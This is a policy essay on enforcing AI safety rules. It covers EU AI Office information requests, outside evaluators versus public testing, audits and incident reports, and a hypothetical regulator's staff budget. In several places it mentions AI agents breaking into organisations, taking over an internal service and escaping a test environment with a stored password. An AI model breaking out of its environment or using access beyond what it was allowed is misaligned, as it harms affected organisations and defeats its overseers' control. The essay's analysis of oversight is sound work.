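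The EU therefore meets the accountability test well when it punishes a developer, because everyone knows who decided, the company's lawyers have the facts, and a court can overturn the decision. It meets the test less well when it leaves a dangerous model alone, since there are no findings to answer and no fine for a court to review. Members of the European Parliament can ask questions, and in November the AI Office briefed an advisory forum of commercial and non-commercial members on its enforcement work, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). But developers' answers are largely confidential, so both groups probably lack the facts to show that the office should have acted.

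### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, and developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions.

In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen said the Commission's safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In October, she added that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

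Much of the first round was about copyright. More than 30 companies, which the Commission didn't name, had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP story in The Star, describes the requests as preliminary to any formal investigation. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine.

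Some leading developers got no safety questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. This fits the AI Office's stated preference for holding "technical compliance dialogues" before using its formal powers, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. Such talks can be faster and friendlier than a legal demand, and engineers may speak more freely. But it is harder to hold anyone responsible for them, because an informal question need not state a legal basis or a deadline.

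The Commission's tone hardened after the German wiki incident. On 11 September a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, and Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

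In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their agents had broken into any organisations based in the EU. Formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg story that Stanciuc summarises.

That would be five or six months after the Hugging Face break-in, which is not slow by the standards of EU enforcement. Christoph points out that the Commission opened its first case under the EU's law on large online platforms within months, but imposed no fines in the first year. However, AI developers replace their main product every few months, which online platforms don't usually do.

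### What these powers add to audits and reports

If a developer refuses to show an auditor a record, the auditor can complain publicly or leave, but it still won't have the record. For example, if outside researchers had asked for the messages in which OpenAI's staff decided on 27 June to let the hacking test continue, OpenAI could have refused without breaking any law. If the AI Office had asked for the same messages, and the AI Act covers the incident, OpenAI could have been fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for refusing or for providing a misleading selection.

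The power to demand information can also make a sparse incident report useful, because officials can require the details it leaves out. California's SB 53 doesn't give Cal OES this power.

Such a power can work even if officials don't use it. A developer that expects a formal demand may cooperate with its auditor first. When the Commission asked in August how much access outside evaluators get, it gave developers a reason to offer more.

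Officials also need auditors and incident reports to learn what information to demand. A request under the AI Act must specify the information that the Commission wants, which is difficult if the Commission doesn't know the model exists. If an auditor noted that an internal model failed a security test in May, the AI Office could request information about that test.

### Leicht's case for outside evaluators

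People who agree that officials must keep the final decisions still disagree about who should gather the evidence. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in September 2026 that the US government should rely on outside evaluators. They would investigate incidents, and a few of them would work permanently inside each leading developer, where they could read logs and internal discussions, question executives and contact officials directly. Leicht gives four reasons:

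1. Skill. The US government doesn't have enough experts for the job. Evaluators such as METR have proved their ability and can hire quickly.
2. Politics. Several departments want to run AI policy. If one of them builds up expertise and another wins control, the expertise may go to waste, whereas an outside group can work for whoever wins.
3. Trust. Evaluators know developers' safety teams and understand how they talk. The same teams might go quiet if officials from the National Security Agency joined their online discussions.
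4. Freedom. Stationing officials inside private companies would be too intrusive. Leicht compares it to the Chinese Communist Party's presence in Chinese companies and wants a layer of separation.

The argument from skill holds for staff numbers but less so for talent. Transformer reported in July that CAISI had some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Outside groups have gaps too. Leicht considers METR the closest to being able to do the whole job and thinks Apollo Research is getting there, but describes the others as far from it.

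The political argument is persuasive about keeping expertise together, but an administration that paid little attention to CAISI's tests could also ignore METR's.

Leicht's layer of separation could be thin. Leicht would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will act in time, so the plan could start with a White House official phoning a company and telling it to let evaluators in. Leicht thinks companies would comply because they fear the consequences of refusing. Such a call has no stated legal basis and gives a court little to review, and the public might never learn who made it. Leicht calls governing this way "objectionable" but thinks it may be the only option.

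The most serious objection is the risk of capture, which means that evaluators come to see things as the developer does. The trust that Leicht values makes this more likely. Leicht acknowledges the danger but expects it to shrink once the government requires evaluations, because evaluators will no longer need the developer to invite them.

The evidence from Gujarat suggests that requiring audits is not enough. Audits there were already compulsory, and they became more honest only under a system that changed who assigned, paid and checked the auditors. Leicht suggests rotating evaluators and bringing in more of them, and accepts that government staff would have to oversee them, but considers this "a bit easier" than overseeing the training of frontier models. In the invented staffing example, checking the auditors also took less work than testing every model (240 staff-weeks compared with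 1,800).

### The case for public testing

Supporters of public testing see the same shortage of experts and want to fix it inside government. Officials deciding whether to block a model need advice from people who understand the evidence and don't rely on the developer for access or income. A public office can provide that advice and combine test results with classified intelligence that a private auditor would rarely see. Britain's AISI has shown that a government can build such an office.

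In the United States, the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million for CAISI, according to Transformer. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's work into law but raise its budget only to $20 million, because of a House limit on spending. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

Political interference is the main danger. The White House has already removed one head of CAISI and stopped its reports, and a president could treat a larger office the same way. The AI Security and Innovation Act would order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, and some legislators have considered other departments, such as Energy or State. A move might help, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote economic growth, and that could conflict with safety. But the president could still interfere after a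 move, because the president can dismiss the secretary of any department.

Elected leaders should be able to dismiss officials who do their job badly, so accountability doesn't require testers to be independent of politicians. But voters can judge whether a dismissal was justified only if they know what the testers found. A law could require the testing office to publish a summary of each test by a fixed date, with dangerous details removed. This might protect the public better than guaranteeing the job of the office's head.

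### Standards set by government

The coalition letter of 16 September, signed by 20 organisations and five individuals, is mainly about who should write the rules (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories argue that AI companies have repeatedly released products that endanger users, and that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether the companies follow best practice or even their own commitments. They conclude that Congress should empower the government to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" and leave states free to add to them.

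These premises don't fully establish the conclusion. If the problem is that outsiders can't see what companies do, mandatory audits and incident reports might solve it without a government standard. Illinois's law is a better argument for public standards, because a company that promises little can pass every audit under it.

Officials need considerable skill to write good standards, and they could lose it. The letter leaves open who should carry out the audits it calls for. If private auditors did them all, government engineers would get no practice. After a few years, they might be unable to tell whether a standard was too weak or out of date. They would then have to ask the auditors or the developers, and companies would again be setting the standards that the government issues.

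A regulator can guard against this by doing some of the testing itself. It could also lend staff to auditors for a few months at a time, though it would then have to keep them away from any decision about the same firm.

### How audits and reports check each other

An incident can expose a poor audit, like a back-check that nobody had to plan or pay for. Suppose an auditor reports in March that a developer's test environment is secure, and in May an agent uses an old password to escape from it. The regulator can then ask whether the auditor looked for stored passwords.

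This makes it riskier for an auditor to hide a fault. In the earlier hypothetical case, the auditor could gain $2 million and had an 8 percent chance of getting caught, so the penalty had to exceed $25 million to deter it. Suppose the hidden fault also has a 15 percent chance of causing an incident that the regulator hears about and traces to the audit. If the two chances are independent, the auditor's chance of getting caught rises to about 22 percent (1 − 0.92 × 0.85 = 0.218), and a penalty above roughly $9.2 million ($2 million ÷ 0.218) is enough.

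Auditors can also find unreported incidents by comparing a sample of a developer's logs with the reports the developer has filed. Anthropic found its fourth break-in just by preparing transcripts for METR. If audits raised the chance of catching a developer that didn't report an incident from 20% to 60%, the expected cost of a $1 million fine would rise from $200,000 to $600,000. Even $600,000 is very little for a large developer, so governments would still need larger fines.

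For this to work, someone has to see both the audits and the incident reports. In California, the Government Operations Agency will decide which auditors to recognise, while Cal OES receives the incident reports. Cal OES may pass reports to other state agencies but doesn't have to. An auditor could therefore keep its recognition after a serious failure at a developer it had praised, because the agency that recognises auditors never heard about the failure. The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act would avoid this by sending audit findings and incident reports to the same official.

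### When both fail

Audits and incident reports can miss the same failures when they rely on the same records. If the developer's monitoring software doesn't detect that an agent has reached the internet, the developer has nothing to report and the auditor finds nothing in the logs. Suppose audits miss 40 percent of serious failures and reports miss 50 percent. If these misses were unrelated, only 20 percent of failures would be missed by both. But if 30 percent of failures are never logged, at least 30 percent will be missed by both, even if the developer and the auditor are honest.

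Misclassifying an incident can have the same effect. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff treated the agents' takeover of an internal service as a software flaw. Staff who think they are fixing an ordinary flaw won't file an AI incident report, and an auditor who asks only for AI incident records won't see the case either.

An auditor that has approved a developer's safeguards will look bad if they fail, so both companies may prefer to stay quiet about the failure or call it minor. A regulator should therefore have someone other than the usual auditor investigate a serious incident.

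Evidence from outside the developer is the best protection against these shared failures. The Hugging Face break-in and the agents on the German wiki were both discovered without an auditor or a legally required report. Whistleblowers and a regulator's own tests can provide similar evidence.

### The example regulator's year

The hypothetical regulator has 1,760 staff-weeks a year. Suppose it checks the auditors who examine all 30 new models, handles incident reports, and fully tests ten of the models itself.

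| Task | Staff-weeks with 600 reports | Staff-weeks with 1,800 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Checking auditors | 240 | 240 |
| Handling incident reports | 496 | 976 |
| Ten tests of its own, at 60 staff-weeks each | 600 | 600 |
| Total | 1,336 | 1,816 |
| Left from 1,760 | 424 | −56 |

With 600 reports, the regulator can do all three jobs and have 424 staff-weeks left. Its own tests take about 14 people's time, which should keep a good part of its staff practiced at testing.

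If the number of reports tripled, the plan would exceed the available staff time by 56 staff-weeks. The regulator could close the gap by dropping one of its ten tests. Managers would be tempted to do this every year, because people complain when a regulator ignores a report, but few outsiders would notice a skipped test. The office could lose its technical skill this way without anyone deciding that it should.

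Other work could take up nearly all of the 424 staff-weeks that appear spare. Examining eight applications for auditors' licences would take 120, and reading ten regular reports from the auditors of the largest developers would take 20, which leaves 284. If a contested enforcement case occupied six technical staff for half their working year, it would take 6 × 22 = 132 staff-weeks. Two such cases would leave only 20.

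The sum also leaves out several jobs, including inventing new tests, helping to write standards, reading developers' confidential risk summaries and following up whistleblowers' claims. It counts only technical staff, so the regulator would also need lawyers, managers, security staff and a computing budget.

A yearly total also doesn't show busy periods. Each full investigation takes eight people eight weeks. If all four investigations began in the same month, they would occupy 32 of the 40 technical staff, and most other work would stop.

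The depth of testing matters most, as it did when the regulator tried to test every model itself. If a thorough test took 200 staff-weeks instead of 60, checking the auditors would take the regulator 660 staff-weeks, because it repeats three audits in full. After also handling 600 incident reports, it would have 604 staff-weeks left, enough for three tests of its own. Examining 30 models at that depth would take about 136 full-time private auditors instead of 41, and it is doubtful that so many qualified people are available.
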